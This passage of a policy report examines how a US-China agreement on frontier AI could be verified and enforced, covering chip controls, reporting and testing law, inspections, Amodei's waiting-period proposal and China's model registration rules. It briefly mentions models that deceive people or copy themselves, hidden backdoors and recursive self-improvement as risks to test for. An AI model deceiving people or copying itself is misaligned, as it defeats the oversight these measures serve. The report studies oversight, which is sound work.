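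The Soviet programme shows that states can cheat in secret when they promise restraint and nobody checks. That is a reason not to sign an AI limit before the tools to verify it exist, but it is not evidence that inspection would fail. R Street also dismisses measurement too quickly. It is right that the number of values in a model is a poor guide to the model's abilities, but most proposals count the operations used in training. That count is more like tonnage, although it becomes less reliable as training methods become more efficient.

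R Street's advice fits the modest steps the two governments have taken so far, but it would rule out a joint slowdown. josefely (2026) argues in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* that a one-sided slowdown would not work, and therefore looks for ways to verify a joint one.

### Anthropic's case for a longer lead

Anthropic wants talks with China on safety but thinks they will work best if the United States is far ahead. Its paper *2028* (May 2026) urges policymakers to close gaps in the chip controls and stop Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones, so that the United States has a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. The company argues that if Chinese laboratories were close behind, firms in both countries would rush to release new models without proper testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate.

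A longer American lead would make cheating less dangerous. If China needed two years to catch up, a secret project that saved it six months would not change who was ahead, and monitors would have more time to find the project. American companies could also slow down for a while without losing the lead. Rhodium Group notes that supporters of strict controls now use this reasoning to argue that, if the technology is dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States can follow them only if something slows China as well.

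But the same lead would make an agreement less attractive to both governments. China would be signing while much further behind, which Goldstein and Salib think it will refuse to do. The United States, two years ahead, might see no need to bargain. The lead would also have to last. AI Frontiers argues that Washington cannot indefinitely prevent China from acquiring more computing power, and Anthropic itself refers to a window that may close. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends, because they would hold back its Chinese competitors.

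### Chips as leverage

Chip controls can help enforce an agreement if Washington can tighten them after a breach or relax them in return for compliance. To do so, it must still have chip sales to cut off or restrictions to lift. If it had already cut off every chip, it could not threaten tighter controls.

Export licences also give Washington little to bargain with if China does not use them, as happened with the H200, an Nvidia chip more powerful than the H100. By May 2026 Washington had licensed sales to ten Chinese technology companies, but Beijing told them not to buy and no chips had shipped, according to the podcast AI, Honestly (2026). Beijing reportedly worried about depending on American chips and disliked a requirement to route them through American territory. The licences apparently still existed in December, since Rhodium Group's scenario for stricter controls includes withdrawing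 them. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* had described the same problem with the earlier decision to license the weaker H20, which it said conflicted with Beijing's push for self-reliance.

Renting computing to Chinese companies might give Washington more leverage than selling them chips. After a breach, a cloud company can end a rental the same day, but chips Nvidia has already sold stay in China. In one of Rhodium Group's scenarios, Chinese companies would rent American computing only through large American cloud providers, which could also see roughly how much their customers used. Beijing would presumably dislike this dependence as much as it disliked the H200.

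### The November 2026 rules

Until November, Chinese companies could get around the chip controls by renting restricted chips in other countries. The Commerce Department then issued a rule to stop this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies based in China. The threshold is 12 million on the department's scale of chip performance, or about 760 H100s. Running at 40 per cent of their top speed, that many chips would need about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the rule covers far less computing power than the largest training runs use. Linked data centres count as one. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

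The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts qualifying American companies there. It makes foreign factories harder for Chinese chip designers to use. Chinese companies can still rent capacity in American data centres and use foreign computing for systems that recommend content, according to *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026).

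The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, which was awkward timing for diplomacy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Bessent, who runs the Treasury, also leads the AI dialogue with China. In September, the Americans had kept chip controls out of their proposal for an incident channel, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Chinese officials may find that separation hard to believe when one department handles both the controls and the talks.

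Guo said the rule "runs counter to the consensus" between the two countries and promised "necessary measures". According to Stan, the trade truce rests partly on an unwritten bargain in which Washington avoids new technology curbs and China keeps supplying critical minerals. China had suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States only until 27 November, so it could restore the ban by letting the suspension lapse. Controls become an obstacle to an AI agreement when Washington sees a rule as closing a loophole but Beijing sees it as a broken promise and expects Washington to break that agreement too.

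### China's own chips

American leverage will shrink as China learns to make more chips. Rhodium Group estimated how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies under two policies:

| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser controls, with rentals through American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
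| Strict controls, well enforced | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls make a large difference in 2027. By 2030, the gap is fivefold under strict controls if Chinese industry succeeds, and also under looser controls if it doesn't. Rhodium Group thinks policy will most likely fall between the two, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation.

Chinese production of AI chips is still small. Anthropic cites an analysis that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent as much in 2027. Chiu (2026) reports in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* that China's new machines for printing circuits are not ready for production. But Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3* reports that the Chinese company Meituan has trained a model on domestic chips, so lack of access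 to Nvidia's chips no longer rules out training altogether.

Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, and others argue that tighter export controls speed up China's effort to replace American chips. Anthropic replies that China began investing heavily in its own industry years before the controls and still lags far behind. Both claims can be true, since controls may increase China's determination while denying it the tools it needs. A threat to withhold chips will therefore probably be most useful for enforcing an agreement in the next few years. A longer agreement would need other penalties as well.

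### Responding to a breach

The simplest response to a breach is to stop complying too. If China broke a limit on training, American companies could resume large runs with about seven times as much compute as China or more, and China would have good reason to fear the result. China's threat to resume training is weaker because it has fewer chips, so it would probably answer an American breach by withholding minerals. A renewed race would also bring back the danger the agreement was meant to reduce, so a government that feared an accident might hesitate to resume racing.

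Trade penalties can discourage a breach in advance but will rarely stop one already under way. In the earlier example of a 90-day training run, monitors might notice something on day 60. A new export ban would not remove the chips already in use. Ending the rental would stop a run in foreign data centres. If the chips were inside China, only the Chinese government could stop the run in time, and the penalty would have to be serious enough to make Beijing act within weeks.

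Minor breaches call for mild responses. If a company reported a training run a week late, a ban on all chip sales would be out of proportion, and the threat of one would encourage governments to hide honest mistakes. The parties could first demand an explanation, then require extra inspections, and suspend rentals or the servicing of chipmaking machines only if the breach continued. Chiu notes that American and allied companies still service such machines in China, which speeds the country's progress. The effects of suspending service would build gradually, and the companies could resume it once China complied.

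Washington and Beijing would also need to agree on how a penalty ends. If China thought the November rule would stay in force regardless of what China did, it would expect no relief from removing a secret cluster. An agreement could set a date for reviewing each penalty and specify the evidence required to lift it.

### Third countries

Many of the relevant data centres and suppliers are outside both countries. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia. Unless the host countries admitted inspectors, companies could evade an agreement by moving their largest training runs abroad.

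The November rule could help with part of this. Operators now have to find out which customers have Chinese parent companies and how much computing they provide to those customers, and Washington will learn from licence applications where some of them are. But the information goes only to the American government, and the rule does not cover American companies that train abroad. Beijing would want equivalent information about those companies.

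Allies also affect how much a penalty would hurt China. The most advanced chips and the machines that make them come from Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan as well as the United States. If Washington stopped servicing Chinese chip factories but companies in these countries took over the work, China would lose little. The allied governments would want a say in what counts as a breach, since a penalty would reduce their companies' sales. Washington would have to secure their support for a penalty before a breach, because negotiating it afterwards could take longer than the prohibited training run.

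Enforcement can also turn a host country against the agreement. Rhodium Group reports that on 23 November the Commerce Department restricted exports to seven organisations in Southeast Asia, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Malaysia and Thailand now need American licences for advanced chips and may also lose Chinese customers. They would have a stronger reason to admit inspectors if an agreement offered easier access to chips in return.

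## What the United States would have to put into law

If a president promised China that American companies would report, test or limit their training, the government would need legal authority to make them do so. It would first have to define which developers and data centres the rules covered. It would then need powers to demand reports, have models tested, stop a training run or a release, and make companies protect their weights. If the agreement provided for inspections, the government would also need powers to make companies admit inspectors and to punish anyone who lied to them. In December 2026 the government held only parts of these powers, and most came from laws written for other purposes.

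### Defining who is covered

Congress could borrow a definition from SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later training, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

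Neither threshold would suit an agreement with China well. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so they fall outside the definition. The revenue test exempts small firms from the heaviest duties, but it would also exempt a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and almost no sales. Beijing could reasonably object to that exception. A limit on training would have to bind anyone with enough chips to exceed it.

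SB 53 does not regulate data centres. A federal law would need to cover cloud providers and other chip owners, who may know little about the models their customers train. It would also have to cover American companies' data centres abroad; otherwise a company could move a forbidden training run to Malaysia. Congress can do this, as it already applies tax and sanctions laws to Americans overseas.

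### Reports of training runs and chips

The United States briefly required such reports. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, to make AI developers report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, how they protected the model weights, and the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and size. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but never finalised it. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as defunct.

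The order set its cluster threshold at a theoretical 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. Running at 40 per cent of its top speed, a cluster of that size would complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. A site with 32,000 chips could do the same run in 90 days, and its owner would not have had to report it. A new law should set the two thresholds together, so that every reportable run takes place in a cluster that must also be reported.

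A president could probably revive the duty to report by executive order, as long as Congress keeps renewing the Defense Production Act. Companies might challenge the order in court, citing *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), in which the Supreme Court ruled that agencies need clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. A new statute would be safer, and the next president could not revoke it alone.

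The incident channel with Beijing also depends on reports from companies. No federal law specifically requires a developer to tell the federal government when its model does something dangerous, so Bessent might have nothing to pass on. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report critical incidents to the state's emergency office, which would be far too slow for a warning line between governments, but they must tell the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours.

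State laws also may not last. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Even if the laws survive, California cannot negotiate with China, and if the federal government relied on differing state rules, it would be promising things that only some companies were required to do.

### Testing by someone competent

CAISI has the expertise to test frontier models but depends on companies' consent. In a May letter to the White House, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) pointed out that CAISI had already signed agreements with frontier laboratories. The group wanted CAISI to advise on reviews until Congress created a dedicated agency with enough technical staff and money.

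The executive order Trump signed in early June kept testing voluntary. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) lists reducing burdensome regulation among the order's goals and says the order calls for the government to work "collaboratively" with industry. According to Fortune (2026), the government would have 30 days to review a model, less than some in the industry had expected. Trump had refused to sign an earlier version in May because he did not want to endanger the American lead. Thirty days may be enough for a standard set of tests, but it leaves little time to investigate a surprising result.

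The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework for these reviews in early August and kept it secret, according to the Center for American Progress. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than 20 other groups, from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to the consumer organisation Public Citizen, wrote to the White House about releasing it. The review procedure does not need to be secret, even if parts of a cyber test may need to be. Chinese officials could not rely on a review if they did not know which models it covered or what happened to a model that failed.

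Illinois has passed SB 315, which is stricter than California's rule and requires audits starting in 2028. Audits of this kind typically check whether a company follows its own safety plan, which is useful but doesn't replace testing what the model can do. They also wouldn't be available for the first year of an agreement that began in 2027.

### Stopping a release or a training run

The government has shown that it can force a model off the market. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Fable and Mythos models, an action the Center for American Progress calls unprecedented. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The June order disclaims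 any licensing requirement, but companies now face something close to the de facto licensing system that Lawfare's title describes.

Export controls can affect a product sold in the United States because American law treats disclosing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the country, and a company that sells a model online cannot easily keep every foreigner out. Export controls are much weaker against training. If American employees trained a model in Texas and showed it to no foreigner, there would be no export to control, but a training limit would have to stop them.

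The June action is also a poor model for carrying out an agreement. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most such decisions from the usual requirements for public procedure and court review. A company could lose its main product for weeks without a clear way to contest the decision, and a president could use the same power against a company he disliked. A better law would state the grounds for stopping a run, set a deadline for the decision and allow a quick appeal.

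A company told not to publish its AI model's weights might argue that the order violated the First Amendment, because federal courts in the 1990s treated computer source code as a form of speech. The comparison is weakened by the fact that weights are a list of numbers few people could read, but the question is unsettled.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, less than a week after Xi's state visit began, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The two-page text asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

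- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The accord covers training as well as release, whereas the June order's review covers only finished models. But the accord's reports go to the company's own board, so the government might never hear that an auditor had found a developer skipping its tests, and it could not assure Beijing that developers were complying. Mascellino reports that the accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu,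 2026) describes the terms similarly.

The text allows that Congress might eventually turn the measures into law. That would be a reasonable starting point, since six companies have already accepted the principle of outside audits. Congress would also have to require that the audit findings be sent to a regulator, and extend the rules to companies that did not sign.

### Stolen weights and false reports

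Federal law punishes people who steal model weights. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 covers the theft of trade secrets, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers hacking. Neither law requires a company to protect its weights well. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled exports of the weights of the most capable closed models, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights but does not set a security standard.

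Preventing model theft matters for an agreement because a thief can get around every limit on who may train or release a model. If a criminal group stole a model that Washington had promised to hold back, the United States would have broken its promise because a company was careless. A law could set stricter security standards for more capable models and require developers to pass an inspection before training starts.

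Under a general federal law, anyone who knowingly makes a materially false statement to a federal agency can go to prison for up to five years. This would cover a false report on a training run, even a voluntary one. But the law generally doesn't punish a company that says nothing, so it is of limited use until Congress creates a duty to report. California's SB 53 punishes failures to report as well as certain false statements, but its fines stop at $1 million per violation. For companies with the heaviest duties, that is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, and far less than a frontier model is worth. A training limit would need fines based on revenue, personal liability for executives, or the power to switch off the chips.

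### Amodei's outline of a federal law

The most detailed recent proposal from inside the industry, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), would fill several of these gaps. In June, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and argued that his industry needed a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block or reverse a release. His outline of possible legislation, published on 30 November, has five principles.

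Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or deploying one internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that sensitive details would go to independent evaluators or regulators instead. The timing is valuable because a regulator who hears about a model at the start of training can still stop the run and notify another government of it.

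Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test every frontier model for biological threats, cyberattack capabilities, loss of control and other threats to national security. The government could block a commercial release, an internal deployment or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

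Evaluators would also work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. They would judge whether the company's safety practices were adequate and check that it followed them as described. Of the five principles, this one would probably help an agreement most, because an evaluator who sees internal messages and computing logs might notice a training run that the company had not declared, or a test that its staff had deliberately made easy.

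The outline's speed limit is meant to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve later models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait. Meanwhile, the company could continue its research with the previous model.

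Amodei's last principle is to moderate "the rate at which AI capabilities advance across the industry". According to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, prefers to cap the computing that companies devote to AI research. A cap would be easier to verify under an agreement, because monitors could check computing logs, while a rule about abilities would depend on disputed tests. But a company could evade a cap by finding more efficient methods or mislabelling its research.

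Amodei would let states pass stricter laws than the federal one and would keep companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they obeyed the law, according to passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Stricter state laws would not endanger an agreement with China, since a company can comply with both an international limit and a stricter Californian one. Conflicting definitions and reporting deadlines would still be a nuisance, but Congress could standardise them.

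None of the five principles, as Stanton describes them, would require chip owners to declare their holdings or admit foreign inspectors. Amodei also wants Washington to pursue coordination with China on AI safety, but the specific measures he adds would keep technology from China by stopping shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment, blocking Chinese access to remote data centres, and protecting American model weights and research. His outline would give Washington most of what it needs to carry out a testing agreement, but much less of what it needs for a limit that each side can check.

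### How much the waiting period would buy

Anthropic has begun to apply a shorter wait to itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to improve later ones. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has also delayed the first large training run of its next generation by at least six weeks and is moving more than 100 staff to safety and security work.

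These waits delay progress by less than their full length, because researchers keep working with the previous model. Suppose the older model lets them work 80 per cent as fast as the new one would. A 60-day wait then delays progress by 60 × 0.2 = 12 days. If the company released ten models in succession, each after a 60-day wait, the delays would total about four months.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, reached a similar figure using the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might speed up its own development. In that model, the 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days. Lifland used the group's modelling to estimate that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. In the same modelling, a six-week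 delay to one training run gained only two or three days, though Lifland thinks that figure is somewhat too low.

All these estimates come from the same family of models and depend on uncertain assumptions about how much AI speeds up research. In all of them, the wait alone would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei has said could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland wants a longer wait and thinks making AI safe would take many years, more time than the American lead allows without China's cooperation.

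A waiting period would still give regulators useful practice for an agreement. They would learn how to tell which model a company's researchers were using, something a power meter cannot show. They might also learn how companies evade the rule, for instance by releasing many small improvements that each fall just short of "significantly greater" ability.

### Regulatory capture and other objections

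David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar and still a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", which means that companies shape regulation to benefit themselves, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). A large developer can afford lawyers, auditors and safety staff more easily than a small one, so a rule that costs every company the same amount helps the largest.

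Sacks directed this criticism at a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that leading models use about a hundred times more than this and that the threshold would burden smaller and independent developers. His comparison does not fit most of Anthropic's 2026 models, which used less than 10²⁶ operations. The company has also recommended the 10²⁵ threshold only for large developers.

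A run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 3,200 H100s for 90 days, or 6.9 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $14 million. A developer who can afford that could probably afford to file a report, but might struggle to pay for embedded evaluators and a full set of outside tests. Congress could address most of this concern about cost by requiring only a report at 10²⁵ operations and adding the expensive duties when a model proves dangerous. It could also pay for the tests itself.

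The charge of self-interest has some merit, because Anthropic would gain from rules that its smaller competitors could not afford. But the proposed speed limit would also hold back Anthropic, and Amodei wants the company to remain liable for harm. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that his proposals had been poorly received outside Anthropic. That describes the White House better than the industry, since VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had called for strict limits on the same day as Anthropic.

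Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks wants product liability lawsuits, rather than a system of government approval, to discipline AI companies. He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but it cannot carry out an arms control agreement, because nobody has grounds to sue over a forbidden training run that has caused no harm.

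In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) supports developing pacing rules but complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice. He worries that if experts do not prepare workable mechanisms now, policymakers will adopt a flawed one after a scare. The Institute for Progress also fears that a backlash will produce crude measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. China could easily check such a ban from satellite pictures, but the ban would also stop computing unrelated to frontier models.

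### Companies that slow down together

A voluntary slowdown may break antitrust law, which restricts agreements among competitors to limit production. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei has asked for a narrow waiver for safety talks. Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A federal law that set the pace would largely avoid the problem, because each company would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its rivals.

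### The Congress that sits from January 2027

Democrats take control of both houses in January. A spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, said in November that AI regulation would be a top priority, Stanton reports. The new Congress had no bills before it in early December, because members can introduce them only once it meets. Bills the old Congress does not pass by 3 January lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

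Several drafts of federal AI legislation could be revived. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, mentions the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that appeared in June, the same week as OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, report that members of the Senate Commerce Committee were holding bipartisan talks in September, and that OpenAI supported the talks more strongly than the other companies did. By the end of November, Stanton described federal AI legislation as largely stalled.

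Amodei also supports three export bills, which Mowshowitz lists as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. MATCH would press allied countries to adopt the same controls on chipmaking equipment as the United States, and AI Overwatch would give Congress a say over sales of advanced chips to China. Only the Chip Security Act, through its location checks, would help much with verification. None of the three would regulate how American companies train their models.

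Trump could veto a broader law. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expected a veto, and that a bipartisan majority of two thirds in both houses, enough to override it, was possible but unlikely. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought Republicans might cooperate after seeing the consequences of inaction. An agreement with China could make a veto less likely, because a president who had negotiated it would have a reason to sign the law that carried it out.

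### Inspectors on private property

The United States already allows international inspectors into private chemical factories, under a law Congress passed in 1998 to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention. A law allowing such inspections has to respect the Fourth Amendment, which protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches.

Under the 1998 law, the government must ask the owner's permission before an inspection. If the owner refuses a routine visit to a declared site, officials can obtain an administrative warrant without evidence of a crime by showing that they chose the site under a neutral plan. For a challenge inspection, in which another country alleges a violation, officials need a criminal warrant. This requires a judge to find probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe a search will turn up evidence of a crime. An owner who defies a lawful inspection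 faces a civil penalty of up to $25,000 and, for a knowing violation, up to a year in prison.

The first kind of warrant would suit an AI agreement well. If inspectors picked chips or data centres at random from a register, as Shavit proposed, they could show a judge a neutral plan. A warrant for a challenge inspection would be harder to get. If China suspected a secret training run because satellite pictures showed new cooling equipment on a warehouse in Nevada, a judge might well find that evidence insufficient, since the equipment could serve an ordinary data centre. If China had better evidence from a spy, it would be reluctant to present it in an American court. The MIRI draft's 24-hour deadline for challenge inspections would make getting a warrant even harder.

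An AI law would need separate rules for trade secrets. The 1998 law exempts confidential business information from public requests for government documents, lets companies seek compensation from the United States for certain losses caused by an international inspector, and forbids sending samples to laboratories abroad. An AI law could copy these protections by keeping weights and training records on secured computers inside the country. Compensation would be a bigger problem, because a leaked training method might be worth billions of dollars and it would be hard to prove that a Chinese competitor had learned it from an inspector. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, which the government must pay for if it takes them. It also held that a company has a weaker claim if the law specified beforehand how officials would use the information,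 so Congress should spell out those uses in advance.

The 1998 law also lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. The convention gives states no such general right, and other countries could write the same exception into their own laws. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, so the exception has never been seriously tested.

Under an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in force since 1980, the United States lists civilian nuclear facilities and the agency chooses which to inspect. An additional protocol, in force since 2009, gives the agency more information and access, but the United States obtained an explicit exclusion for activities "with direct national security significance". Congress passed the law implementing the protocol in 2006 and included procedures for consent and warrants.

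The nuclear exclusion does little harm to other countries, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty permits the United States to have nuclear weapons. The inspections mainly show that American industry accepts the same burdens as industry elsewhere. A similar exclusion could defeat the purpose of an agreement to limit AI training, because either government could call a forbidden training run a national security project and move it to a site that inspectors may not enter. A workable law would let the government shield particular information, such as what a military model is for, but not the number of chips or the size of the run.

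### Treaty, statute or signature

A president can make some agreements alone. The 1963 hotline memorandum and the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents took effect without a Senate vote, and an agreement to set up an incident channel or exchange testing methods can do the same. The president could probably also open a government laboratory's data centre to Chinese visitors on his own authority. He must report binding agreements, and significant non-binding ones, to Congress.

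A treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 vote. The Senate approved the New START nuclear treaty by 71 votes to 26 in 2010, but rejected the test ban treaty in 1999, with 48 in favour. Congress can also approve an international agreement by simple majorities in both houses, as it did in 1972 for a temporary limit on American and Soviet missile launchers.

The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 bars officials from committing the country to limit its armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way without a treaty or a further law. It is unclear whether a frontier AI model counts as an armament. The act might not apply to a limit on commercial models alone, but it probably would apply to one that also covered the Pentagon's own projects.

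To enforce a treaty at home, the government would need an implementing law from Congress as well as Senate approval of the treaty. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a treaty can bind the United States internationally without becoming enforceable law at home. The Senate could therefore approve a training limit by 67 votes while an American company remained free to exceed it. Passing the implementing law would usually take 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, as well as a majority in the House.

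A treaty is also easier to undo than a statute. Trump withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019 without a vote in Congress, whereas a president who wants to end a statute needs Congress to repeal it. If Congress made the reporting and testing requirements permanent, American officials would keep receiving the reports and test results even if the agreement with China collapsed.

| Power | Basis in December 2026 | Gap |
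|---|---|---|
| Define covered developers and data centres | SB 53's thresholds for developers | No federal definition, and no duties for chip owners |
| Require reports of training runs and chips | Possibly the Defense Production Act; state rules on incidents | Trump revoked the federal reporting order in 2025 |
| Require competent tests | Voluntary reviews by CAISI; audits in Illinois from 2028 | No federal duty to submit a model |
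| Protect weights | Laws against hacking and theft; SB 53's duty to describe security | No binding security standard |
| Stop a release | Export controls | No open procedure or dependable appeal |
| Stop a training run | No clear power over a purely domestic run | A statute with grounds, deadlines and an appeal |
| Admit inspectors | Models in the chemical weapons and IAEA laws | No equivalent for data centres, and no agreed limit on security exclusions |
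| Punish false reports | General law on false statements; fines under SB 53 | No federal penalty for silence, and state fines too small to deter |

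## What China would have to regulate and enforce

China already regulates AI more heavily than the United States does, but mainly to control the information that reaches the Chinese public. As of December 2026, no Chinese law specifically required a laboratory to test a model for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, before releasing it. No single agency was responsible for judging such tests, and outsiders could see little of how officials enforced the existing rules.

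### How a company registers a chatbot

The main binding rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which supervises online content and data security, issued them with six other agencies. A company must pass a security assessment and register before it offers the Chinese public a service that could influence public opinion. Asia Society describes this registration as the primary clearance mechanism for generative AI.

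The company first tests its model or hires someone to do so. It sends the results to the CAC's provincial office with a description of the training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The provincial office reviews the application, may try out the service, and passes the file to the national CAC for approval. The CAC publishes the names of the hundreds of registered services, but not their test results.

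A technical document from 2024 lists 31 risks to test for, including violations of "core socialist values", discrimination and breaches of privacy. The company must write at least 2,000 questions and show, on a sample of 1,000, that at least 90 per cent of the answers are acceptable. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse.

The same document advises companies to watch for models that deceive people or copy themselves, and for people misusing models to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons. But it sets no test or pass mark for these dangers. A model could pass by giving safe political answers even if nobody had measured how well it could break into a computer network.

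The rules also exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China. A laboratory could train a very capable model and use it for its own research without registering it. Several of the incidents of 2026 involved unreleased American models, and the registration procedure would not have covered similar models in China. The procedure also gives the CAC no way to enforce a limit on training.

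### Frameworks and promises

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, includes a clause on AI that supports research and calls for better risk monitoring. But the clause introduced no new legal requirements, according to *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework covers severe risks in more detail. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which works under the CAC's guidance, wrote it. The second version, from September 2025, added the weapons risks that worry both governments, along with a system for grading risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

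TC260 published version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026 (新华网, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026). Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, one of the experts presenting it, said that it combined companies' self-assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators (央广网, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026). That is close to what a foreign partner would want, but the framework is voluntary guidance. In the 央广网 report, CAC official Wang Zhiwei said that China still lacked routine professional testing for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components, and the strength of safeguards.

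Seventeen Chinese companies have also made voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance, China Daily reported. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, tests models from companies that sign up. In July 2025 it published results for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai), rating two high-risk and nine medium-risk. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that most of the results CAICT reports are anonymous. A foreign government could therefore learn that a problem existed but not which company had to fix it.

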